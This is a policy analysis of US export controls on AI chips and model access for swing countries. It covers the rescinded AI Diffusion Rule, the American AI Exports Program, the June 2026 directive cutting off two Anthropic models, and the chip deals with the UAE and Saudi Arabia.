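National status was open to companies from tier 2 and covered one country at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the quarterly limits so that an approved company would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. By 2027 one such company could have held more than six times its country's ordinary cap. Several companies in the same country could each have held that much, and the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that none of these chips would have counted toward the cap. News reports of "50,000 chips per country" were therefore misleading, because that cap applied only to larger buyers that had not accepted, or could not meet,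 the American conditions.

There were 19 of those conditions. An operator had to be free of ties to military and intelligence bodies in countries such as China and stop relying on Chinese suppliers for AI chips and advanced networking equipment. It had to account for its chips site by site twice a year and could not let anyone use them for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The security requirements included an annual outside audit and server rooms without windows. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country. The Bureau suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a long delay could mean that someone had moved the chips.

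The text is inconsistent about the role of the applicant's government. One passage requires an agreement between the two governments for national status, while another provides only that Washington might seek assurances first. This was a large difference for a company in a swing country, whose access to chips could have depended on diplomacy it did not control.

### A fixed cap in a growing market

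The ordinary cap stayed the same for three years while the market grew. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, a country's cap equal to 1% of the capacity added in the first quarter of 2025 would equal 0.4% of a quarter's additions one year later, 0.16% after two years and about 0.06% after three.

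Individual data centers also exceeded the cap. According to Epoch AI's records, the largest had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, before the rule existed, and of 300,000 by June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site had reached roughly 700,000 by mid-2026, or 14 times the national cap. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPU chips with the computing power of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, or 40 times what one tier 2 country could have bought under ordinary licenses in three years.

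CSIS makes a similar point by converting the cap into newer chips. The cap equals 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, about 22,000 of its B200s or about 13,000 of its GB300s. All three provide the same computing power, so a country would not have lost any, but it would have fallen further behind everyone else. A government that wanted AI in its hospitals and ministries might even have been able to do more with the fixed amount each year, because models were becoming more efficient. The cap would have been a bigger problem for a government that wanted its companies to compete near the frontier.

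The other limits had this problem much less or not at all. A hyperscaler's 7% limit grew with the company. The allowance for national validated end users rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, roughly keeping pace with the market. A growing share of the compute in tier 2 would have belonged to American companies or to local ones that had accepted American conditions.

### Who stood to lose

Malaysia had the most to lose, according to CSIS. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that the country's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it suitable for the newest AI chips. The ordinary cap was 50,000 H100s, which at around 1,000 watts each draw 50 megawatts before cooling and other overheads. That would have filled well under a tenth of Malaysia's planned AI capacity, leaving the rest to validated companies. Many of the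 intended customers were Chinese, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts.

India planned about 3,000 megawatts. It was less exposed because American hyperscalers, which would have had their own allowances, accounted for more of its capacity. But Mukesh Ambani's Reliance Industries had announced a three-gigawatt campus in Gujarat. Even with national status, the company could have had at most 320,000 H100s by 2027, which would have used only about a tenth of that power. CSIS expected the rule to undercut a proposed 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" in Brazil, though such a large project would have struggled to find money and customers anyway.

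Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia, unlike others, had already needed licenses since 2023. The rule would have removed that requirement for their small orders and set a figure for how much they could expect to buy through larger ones. CSIS thought the UAE was well placed to get national status because it had already spent months negotiating over G42.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Oracle calling it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both companies stood to lose business, and Oracle was planning to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7% limit. They also argued that if the United States made its chips hard to buy, most of the world would turn to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

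The Biden administration replied that China had few chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its own advanced chips, and Chinese buyers were still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones. SemiAnalysis projected that China would make 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American AI companies would have 14.3 million chips in the United States, most of them much faster.

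This answer was good on hardware, at least for the three years the cap covered, but weaker against CSIS's argument that tier 2 countries might avoid depending on either power. They could build their own modest computing systems and run open-weight models on them, and the best open models increasingly came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. CSIS expected these countries to drift slowly away from American control without an open break. The government never enforced the caps, so nobody can tell whether CSIS was right.

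The rule also offended allies. It put 19 of NATO's 32 members in tier 2, including Poland and the Baltic states, and it put India in the same group as Yemen. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the rule would have little practical effect on most countries, since few had the money and electricity for very large data centers. CSIS objected that forbidding a country to try is quite different from telling it that it was never likely to win.

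CSIS has the better case on this point. Latvia would probably never have reached its cap, but a public document showed that Washington trusted it less than Ireland, which is not even in NATO. Defenders could say that the tiers reflected safeguards against diversion, not friendship, but that argument would have been more persuasive if the Bureau had told countries how to reach tier 1, as CSIS recommended.

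Complaints about paperwork were more justified for some buyers than for others. The White House argued that the rule would reduce paperwork, since small orders would need no license and a hyperscaler could get one authorization for many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only 800 additional submissions. But that figure leaves out the main costs for a tier 2 company seeking national status, which would have been audits, guards and replacing cheap Chinese equipment.

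Delay was also a problem. The Bureau aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days but set no such target for national ones. Data center builders borrow heavily and must repay their loans whether or not the chips arrive. CSIS expected many of them to lease their buildings to American hyperscalers instead of waiting. This would have suited the administration, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment, wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers.

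### The withdrawal in May 2025

The rule had supporters in both parties. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party urged the Biden administration to go ahead with it. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, praised the approach in a newspaper article he wrote with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. CSIS thought Trump would probably keep and expand the rule, because it gave him a powerful bargaining tool with tier 2 countries.

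On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticizes the rule for burdensome requirements that "would have stifled American innovation" and for damaging relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The department planned to formalize the rescission in a later regulation, promised a replacement rule, and told its enforcement officials not to apply the existing one in the meantime.

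The Trump administration was still concerned about China. On the day of the announcement, the Bureau also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips to train or run Chinese models, and common diversion tactics.

The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) pointed out that the older rules remained in effect. The Gulf states, Vietnam and Central Asia still needed licenses, but now had no published figure for how many chips they could expect. Companies in India, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil could keep importing chips without a license unless they had a parent company in China or another embargoed country.

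## Forms of access: chips, cloud services, export packages and models

The caps withdrawn in May 2025 applied to chips, but a swing country can get American AI without owning any. It can host an American hyperscaler's data center, rent computing power abroad or pay to query an American model. Each choice gives the country a different amount of control, and Washington different options if relations worsen.

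*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies to AI a distinction that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew from financial messaging and the internet. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and monitor its traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. Washington has a great deal of both powers over a model running on American servers, but little of either over chips already running in a foreign company's building.

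### Who controls what

| Form of access | Who controls the hardware | Who can cut it off, and how fast | What the country can do with it | What Washington can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by a local company | The local company | Washington can stop new chips, but installed ones keep running | Train models, run any model it can obtain, sell computing power within the terms of its license | The license application, then whatever reports or inspections the license requires |
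| American hyperscaler's data center in the country | The American company, on land under the host's law | The company, by its own choice or on Washington's orders, potentially the same day; the host can also close the site | Rent capacity nearby, keep data at home, tax and regulate the site | The company's records of its customers, if it must report them |
| Computing power rented from abroad | The foreign provider | The provider or its government, potentially the same day | Train or run models without building anything, but data leaves the country | Who rents and how much, if the provider is American and must report it |
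| Closed American model used over a network | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer or Washington; in June 2026 it took less than a day | Use the model and build applications on it, but not copy it | The developer can see requests and answers, and may share them or have to |

Saudi Arabia is acquiring data centers run by a domestic company and by a foreign cloud provider. On August 31, 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that AMD's AI chips, linked by Cisco's networking equipment, were running in the kingdom for customers of the Saudi AI company Humain. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported the same day that Amazon's cloud project there was ready to launch within the year. Humain can choose which models to run on its own machines, while Amazon decides who gets an account in its data center.

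Humain could keep running its existing machines under an American export ban. Washington threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion of its newest chip rule, but these mostly affect future supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists new license requirements, a lower standing in the export control system and bans on supplying particular companies, along with import restrictions. A company under a supply ban would fall behind gradually as its equipment failed and its competitors installed faster chips.

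The host government also has some power over an American company's data center, because it controls the land, electricity and local courts. It could close the site or seize the chips. But it would then lose the operator's software and engineers, and probably access to more American chips, so the threat gives it more influence over the company's investment than over the service.

US rules favor American-owned data centers. Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts American companies from the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if they meet certain reporting requirements. A Malaysian company has to apply for a license to install the same chips there.

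Renting computing power from abroad suits a company that wants to train a model for a few weeks and has no use for the chips afterward. The company can bring its own data and software, and the provider may know little about the work beyond who is paying and how much computing it uses. A developer that serves a closed model can see much more. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because the work passed through its systems.

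Open-weight models are an exception because once a local company has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the US government can take them back, and outsiders cannot see what the company does with them. The company still needs to own or rent chips to run the models.

A country can own its chips and still depend on an American developer. If a hospital in Riyadh sends patients' records to a closed American model through software on a Saudi server, the developer can still end the service. Egan recommends that Washington help partners get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier-scale computing of their own. She also recommends privacy-preserving technology to ease their concerns about sovereignty. Such technology could keep the hospital's records secret from the developer, but it would not prevent the developer from ending the service.

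### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from American adversaries. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program, which would invite groups of companies to propose full-stack packages that combine American chips, data center equipment, cloud services, models and applications.

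Commerce first asked the public how to design the invitation, with comments due by November 28, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). It then accepted proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A pre-set consortium is a standing team of companies that offers a complete package without having a particular buyer in mind. The package must cover five layers:

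- hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration

Cloud services count toward the hardware layer, so a package can qualify without sending a chip abroad. Salesforce's package, for example, consists of AI agents that run on Salesforce's cloud architecture, use models from Salesforce and other companies, and draw on data managed by Informatica, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A ministry that bought it would get software as a service, but no computing capacity of its own.

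### Who may propose a package

The lead company in each consortium, called the anchor member, must be American, have its main place of business in the United States and have experience selling abroad. An American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot lead. Foreign companies can join as ordinary members, but the International Trade Administration excludes companies based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The ban extends to subcontractors and local partners.

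An export package meets the test for American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from the United States, counting American inputs, assembly and related services. This could be hard for a package built around AI chips, since TSMC makes most of the leading ones in Taiwan, but the Commerce Department can still approve a package that falls short. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, unless the model is Chinese.

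Companies from swing countries can play a larger part in packages for their home markets. In exceptional cases, Commerce may accept a foreign company as the main hardware supplier or the model provider if it decides this serves the American national interest. The department calls such companies National Champion Enterprises. For example, an Indian developer could supply the models for a package sold in India, but not for one sold in Indonesia.

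This is the part of the program closest to what many governments mean by sovereign AI. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, American officials presented the program and spoke of "sovereign-AI toolkits" for partner countries, according to Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports*. A toolkit built on a closed American model would still depend on that model's developer, no matter how much of the rest was local.

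### Federal help and export licenses

The government can help a selected consortium find buyers and financing. The 2025 order lists direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, insurance against political risk and feasibility studies as forms of support. The agencies involved include the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the State Department, according to *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Export-Import Bank launched ExportAI on May 21, 2026, to support exports that Commerce has selected.

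The agencies could already give most of this help. Trump told them to use "available" tools, and each keeps its own lending rules. IFP considers the program's funds far too small to support American companies everywhere, and adds that the government lacks the diplomats and technical staff to negotiate in every market.

Selection can speed up an export license but does not change the conditions for getting one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page promises "prioritized processing" at the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the International Trade Administration's call for proposals states that selection does not guarantee a license, financing or a sale. The department's *FAQs* state that a package will receive "one or more" of the listed benefits when officials judge this to be in the American interest, so even faster licensing is not certain.

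Commerce could hardly promise more at this stage, because a license depends on who will receive the chips and what the recipient will do with them. A pre-set consortium can apply before it has a buyer, so the substantive review has to wait until there is a deal.

Faster license processing also helps buyers in some countries more than in others. Indian companies gain little because they generally need no license, while a Saudi buyer could save months. Buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil have had the same incentive as Saudi buyers since November 19, 2026, when the Bureau's new rule took effect, three days after Commerce announced the first packages.

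### The first 33 packages

The International Trade Administration (2026) announced in July that companies had submitted 78 applications to the export program. The Commerce Department selected 33 on November 16, by which time it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted 19 lead companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several lead companies head more than one group.

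The decisions came later than planned. Commerce had intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. A complete proposal filed on the last day should therefore have had an answer by about September 20, eight weeks before the announcement.

The packages now form what Commerce calls a menu, which American commercial diplomats will present to foreign governments and companies. Each proposal had to name at least one target country or regional bloc and identify the foreign competition there. Commerce advised applicants that their case would be stronger in markets where American involvement could sway a choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. That is close to a definition of a swing country, but applicants could also target whole regions or the entire world, so the list of 33 cannot be used to identify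 which swing countries will receive something. The published accounts by Stan and IANS focus on the companies.

No delivery under any of the 33 packages is publicly known. The packages were less than three weeks old in early December, and selection is not a sales contract. The larger deals have been made outside these packages. Humain's AMD systems were already running 11 weeks before Commerce selected its first package. In November the department made a direct agreement with Qatar's government to allow exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

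These cases lend weight to the argument in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Commerce's preference for contested markets partly addresses this criticism. But the department set no limit on the number of packages, does not rank them and can select one for any foreign market. If 33 packages all have priority for the same loans and licensing staff, priority status alone does little to direct help toward, say, Indonesia instead of a country that would have bought American technology anyway. Officials could still direct help deal by deal, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

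IFP warns that importers could see an offer of long-term partnership as coercive, particularly when Washington is trying to secure their business before China does. A package that supplies everything from chips to applications could make it harder for a swing country to change suppliers later. Under the rules, a consortium must be able to offer all five layers, but a buyer doesn't have to buy all five. On November 30 Commerce was due to open a second route for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a specific deal and need to supply only what that deal requires. A government could use this route to buy American chips and choose its models elsewhere, including from China.

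### The June 2026 directive

While companies were still preparing their proposals, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two of the most advanced American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a particular company without a public rule. Anthropic then needed a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the two models. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

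CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Commerce did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the government acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass had exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

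Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, the more specialized model. Otherwise, only approved American institutions could get Mythos 5. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The next day, Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5, the more widely used model, with tighter safeguards. Most foreign users had been without it for 19 days.

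The first foreign users to regain access were therefore selected partners and Anthropic's own staff. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the exemption did not publicly rank countries, and there is no known order in which countries got Fable 5 back. For a swing country, this was in one way better than the rule's tiers, because its ordinary users did not visibly wait longer than those in a country allied with the US. But its government had no published standard for judging whether its hospitals or banks might count as trusted partners next time.

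### Dependence after the directive

Earlier controls had covered shipments of chips and, nominally, transfers of model weights. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski regarded the June directive as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Until then, American authorities had not generally treated foreign use of online software as an export. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. They usually had no claim under their contracts because their supplier was obeying the law. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

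The episode is weaker evidence of a plan to use models as a weapon against particular countries. Commerce gave a security reason, American customers lost access too, and the directive lasted less than three weeks. The cutoff was so wide partly because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. This may have given foreign users some protection, but it may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that identify users' nationality. With such controls, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans kept working, which would make it much easier for Washington to issue.

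Other developments in June suggest that the government will keep using some of this power regularly. Woodward and Rogoyski point to an executive order that set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. They also cite reports that other leading AI companies have agreed to let the government decide which customers may use their strongest models.

Their closest historical comparison is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although most European governments were American allies. The comparison works well for trust but less well for cost. A navigation system remains useful for many years, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model has been growing by a factor of 2 to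 3.5 each year. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so even a rich swing country would struggle to keep up.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that, instead of training frontier models, most countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep enough computing power under their own control to run models, and have open-weight models ready as a substitute. A health ministry, for example, would use the best American model for ordinary work while testing, on local servers, a downloaded model that could take over essential tasks. The substitute would probably be less capable, and the ministry would have to pay for chips it did not always need.

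This advice goes against American policy, which favors data centers that American companies own and services Washington can monitor. After June 2026, a cautious government has more reason to ask for its own chips. It also has reason to ask for written terms on model access, because chips alone would not have kept Fable 5 running.

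## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: what was exchanged

The UAE and Saudi Arabia need the loans and guarantees in the American AI Exports Program less than other swing countries do. They mainly want Washington's permission to fill their data centers with American chips. Each has built its plans around one state-backed company, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh. The UAE started earlier, gave up more and has better terms. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy advanced chips without a license, while Humain still needs one.

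### G42's break with Huawei

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. Until about 2024, the company's data centers were full of Chinese technology, according to the Italian newspaper Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to move key parts of its infrastructure there. Around the same time, G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies.

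A contract between Microsoft and G42 governs their partnership. It is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement because the American and Emirati governments helped negotiate it. Both companies promise to obey American export law, raise security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology, and a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. The text is secret, but Microsoft has said that G42 would check its customers' identities to keep out Chinese entities.

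CSET points out that G42 made its own corporate decisions to drop Huawei and sell its Chinese holdings, under geopolitical pressure but without a contractual requirement. Microsoft might therefore have no claim against G42 if it went back to Chinese suppliers at a site Microsoft doesn't run. Any penalty would depend on how Washington treated G42's next purchase.

In September 2024 the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. Microsoft runs its cloud there inside a G42 data center, with limits on who may use the chips. Both the contract and the approval appear to cover only the systems Microsoft runs, not G42's projects with other suppliers, which became much more important in 2025.

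### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, in the same week his administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 15 he and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would lead a group of American partners in building it, starting with one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments also created the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework for technology cooperation.

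The first gigawatt is known as Stargate UAE. G42 pays for it and provides the land and buildings. Nvidia supplies chips, and OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies are expected to run the AI systems. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. According to CSET, 100,000 of these would reportedly go to G42's own systems and 400,000 to American companies operating in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

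Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain that same month, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Nvidia agreed to supply a first batch of 18,000 GB300 chips, its newest Blackwell model, for a planned 500-megawatt cluster. Amazon and Humain announced they would invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", on top of the $5.3 billion Amazon was already putting into an ordinary cloud region in the kingdom. Humain says it aims to handle 7% of the world's AI work by 2030, using 6.6 gigawatts of capacity.

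The plans grew when the Saudi crown prince visited Washington in November 2025. Humain announced that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain for his company xAI (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). These were statements of intent, and the chips still needed export licenses. Just Security had suggested after the May tour that the administration might not yet have settled crucial details of its deals.

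### Public terms and reported terms

The day after the Abu Dhabi ceremony, *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposed judging the deals by whether Trump had used America's considerable leverage to minimize risk. The test is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply, because the governments have released few of the deals' terms.

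The UAE's most important public obligation is to match the AI infrastructure it builds at home with investment in the United States. In July 2026 it reaffirmed a promise of "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The announcement gives no amount or deadline and doesn't specify whether the UAE has to match dollars or gigawatts.

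In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington listed data centers, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals among his country's American investments. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published by the US government in the Federal Register (2026), puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. This total includes metals and aviation, so it can't show whether the UAE is matching what it spends on AI in Abu Dhabi.

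Other Emirati obligations are known only from news reports. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Less is known about Saudi obligations. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* (November 2025) mentions an AI partnership agreement with Saudi Arabia but does not list what the kingdom promised.

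| Who gives | Term | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Matching investment in American AI infrastructure | Public, without an amount or deadline: Bureau of Industry and Security |
| UAE | Money for Stargate's data centers in the United States | News reports: The Straits Times |
| UAE | An end to AI ties with China | News reports: The Straits Times |
| United States | Up to 500,000 Blackwell chips a year for the UAE | News reports: CSET |
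| UAE | Four-fifths of those chips to go to American companies in the UAE, one-fifth to G42 | News reports: CSET |
| G42 and Humain | Security and reporting rules attached to their 2025 licenses | Public that they exist, but not what they require: U.S. Department of Commerce |
| G42 and Humain | No Chinese technology or staff; activity logs, audits and American inspections | Expected as license conditions in late 2025: CSET |

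The terms that would do most to limit risk have no public text. If American companies run four-fifths of the chips, they will control most of the UAE's new compute. But nobody outside the two governments can check whether the split is binding or how long it lasts.

### Who runs the machines in four projects

CSET compared four of the Gulf projects in October 2025 and found that they differ a great deal in who operates the computing systems.

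| Project | Buildings | Computing systems | American oversight in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 owns and operates them | Microsoft runs its own cloud | Export license, plus the contract with arbitration in London |
| Stargate UAE | G42 owns and operates them | OpenAI, Oracle and others expected to run the core AI systems | Framework between the governments, with details still under negotiation |
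| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Ownership not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs Saudi models | Ordinary export controls |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | Ordinary export controls |

If a company with hidden Chinese owners tried to rent thousands of chips at the Microsoft site, Microsoft's staff could see the account, refuse it and report it. At Humain's Nvidia sites, Humain would make that decision. Nvidia has sold the hardware but does not run it, so Washington would have to rely on reports from Humain, inspections or intelligence. CSET therefore considers the Nvidia project the one that gives Saudi Arabia the most autonomy and carries the highest risk of being used in ways that diverge from American interests.

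The differences came partly from how closely American officials were involved. The Microsoft contract followed months of attention from several government departments and Congress, while the Saudi projects received less. Since CSET's analysis, Washington has signed its agreement with Saudi Arabia and licensed chips for both countries, so the oversight column is out of date. The comparison of who runs the machines is still useful, because a license does not change who operates them.

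### The November 2025 licenses

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department announced the first known approvals for G42 and Humain to buy advanced chips for themselves. The limit was the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips for each company, or 70,000 altogether. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the figure as "each" for Bloomberg, based on a statement the department emailed. The department's announcement is ambiguous because it described both companies as "receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" chips. Some news reports, such as Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025), used wording that suggests a shared total.

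The approvals were small compared with the plans. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute estimated that a gigawatt of compute takes roughly 500,000 chips. Each company's share of a gigawatt is then:

35,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.07, or 7%

At about 2,000 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. They are about 6% of the 600,000 chips Humain said it would buy. Power use per chip varies with the hardware. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, from October 2026, has about 27,000 chips using up to 84 megawatts, or 3,100 watts each. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 110 megawatts.

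CSET expected the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE to hold around 100,000 GB300s, but by the Middle East Institute's ratio these would use only 200 megawatts, the size of the project's first part. CSET's number may therefore describe that part rather than the full gigawatt. At the same ratio, filling all five gigawatts would take 2.5 million chips, which is the number Il Foglio gives for the finished campus and equals five years of imports at the reported rate of 500,000 a year.

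The approvals look larger compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, which ordinarily capped a whole country at the equivalent of about 13,000 GB300s over three years. G42 and Humain each got permission for 2.7 times as many in one announcement.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing with them when the department announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute, which supports the deals, urged the department to publish the requirements and set a timetable for delivery. Companies can't plan a large data center around unknown conditions, and chips lose value quickly while a license is pending.

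### License-free chips for the UAE

The UAE got much more on July 10, 2026, when the Bureau moved it from group D:4, whose members need chip licenses, to A:5, a group of favored partners. This alone would have ended the license requirement for the whole country, so the Bureau wrote a separate requirement for the UAE and exempted certain buyers from it:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
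- G42 and its cloud company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers can import, and it does not mention the reported split between G42 and American companies. The US government's general bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has to decide within 30 days.

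G42 and Core42 have temporary approval, which expires on April 6, 2027, unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. If the two companies have not become American by then, the rule lets them apply to keep their status, although Il Foglio reported that G42 must become an American company within nine months. American incorporation would bring G42 more fully under American law, but Sheikh Tahnoon could presumably still control it, since the rule does not limit Emirati ownership.

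In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return. The Bureau gives mostly military reasons, citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. The Emirati investment promise was already part of the May 2025 framework. The only possible new concession on AI in public view is that G42 might become an American company.

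The rule also makes it harder to manage what CSET in 2025 called "drift", where a site expands in steps that each look minor until it is far larger than anything American officials reviewed. In CSET's hypothetical case, a Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. G42 can now expand without applying for a license at any step, so officials would have to notice the growth from its records or from inspections.

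Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. Congress could make future approvals harder for both countries. In November 2026, after a change of leadership at Nvidia, senior members of both parties pressed for chip controls in the annual defense bill. Winter-Levy told Hancock he expected Nvidia to honor its contracts in the Gulf but to look more closely at how buyers use the chips.

### War, construction and what is running

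After the war with Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

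Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. It would probably build a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus of ten square miles. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The sources expected the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site with better protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not determine how much the changes would add to the cost or the schedule.

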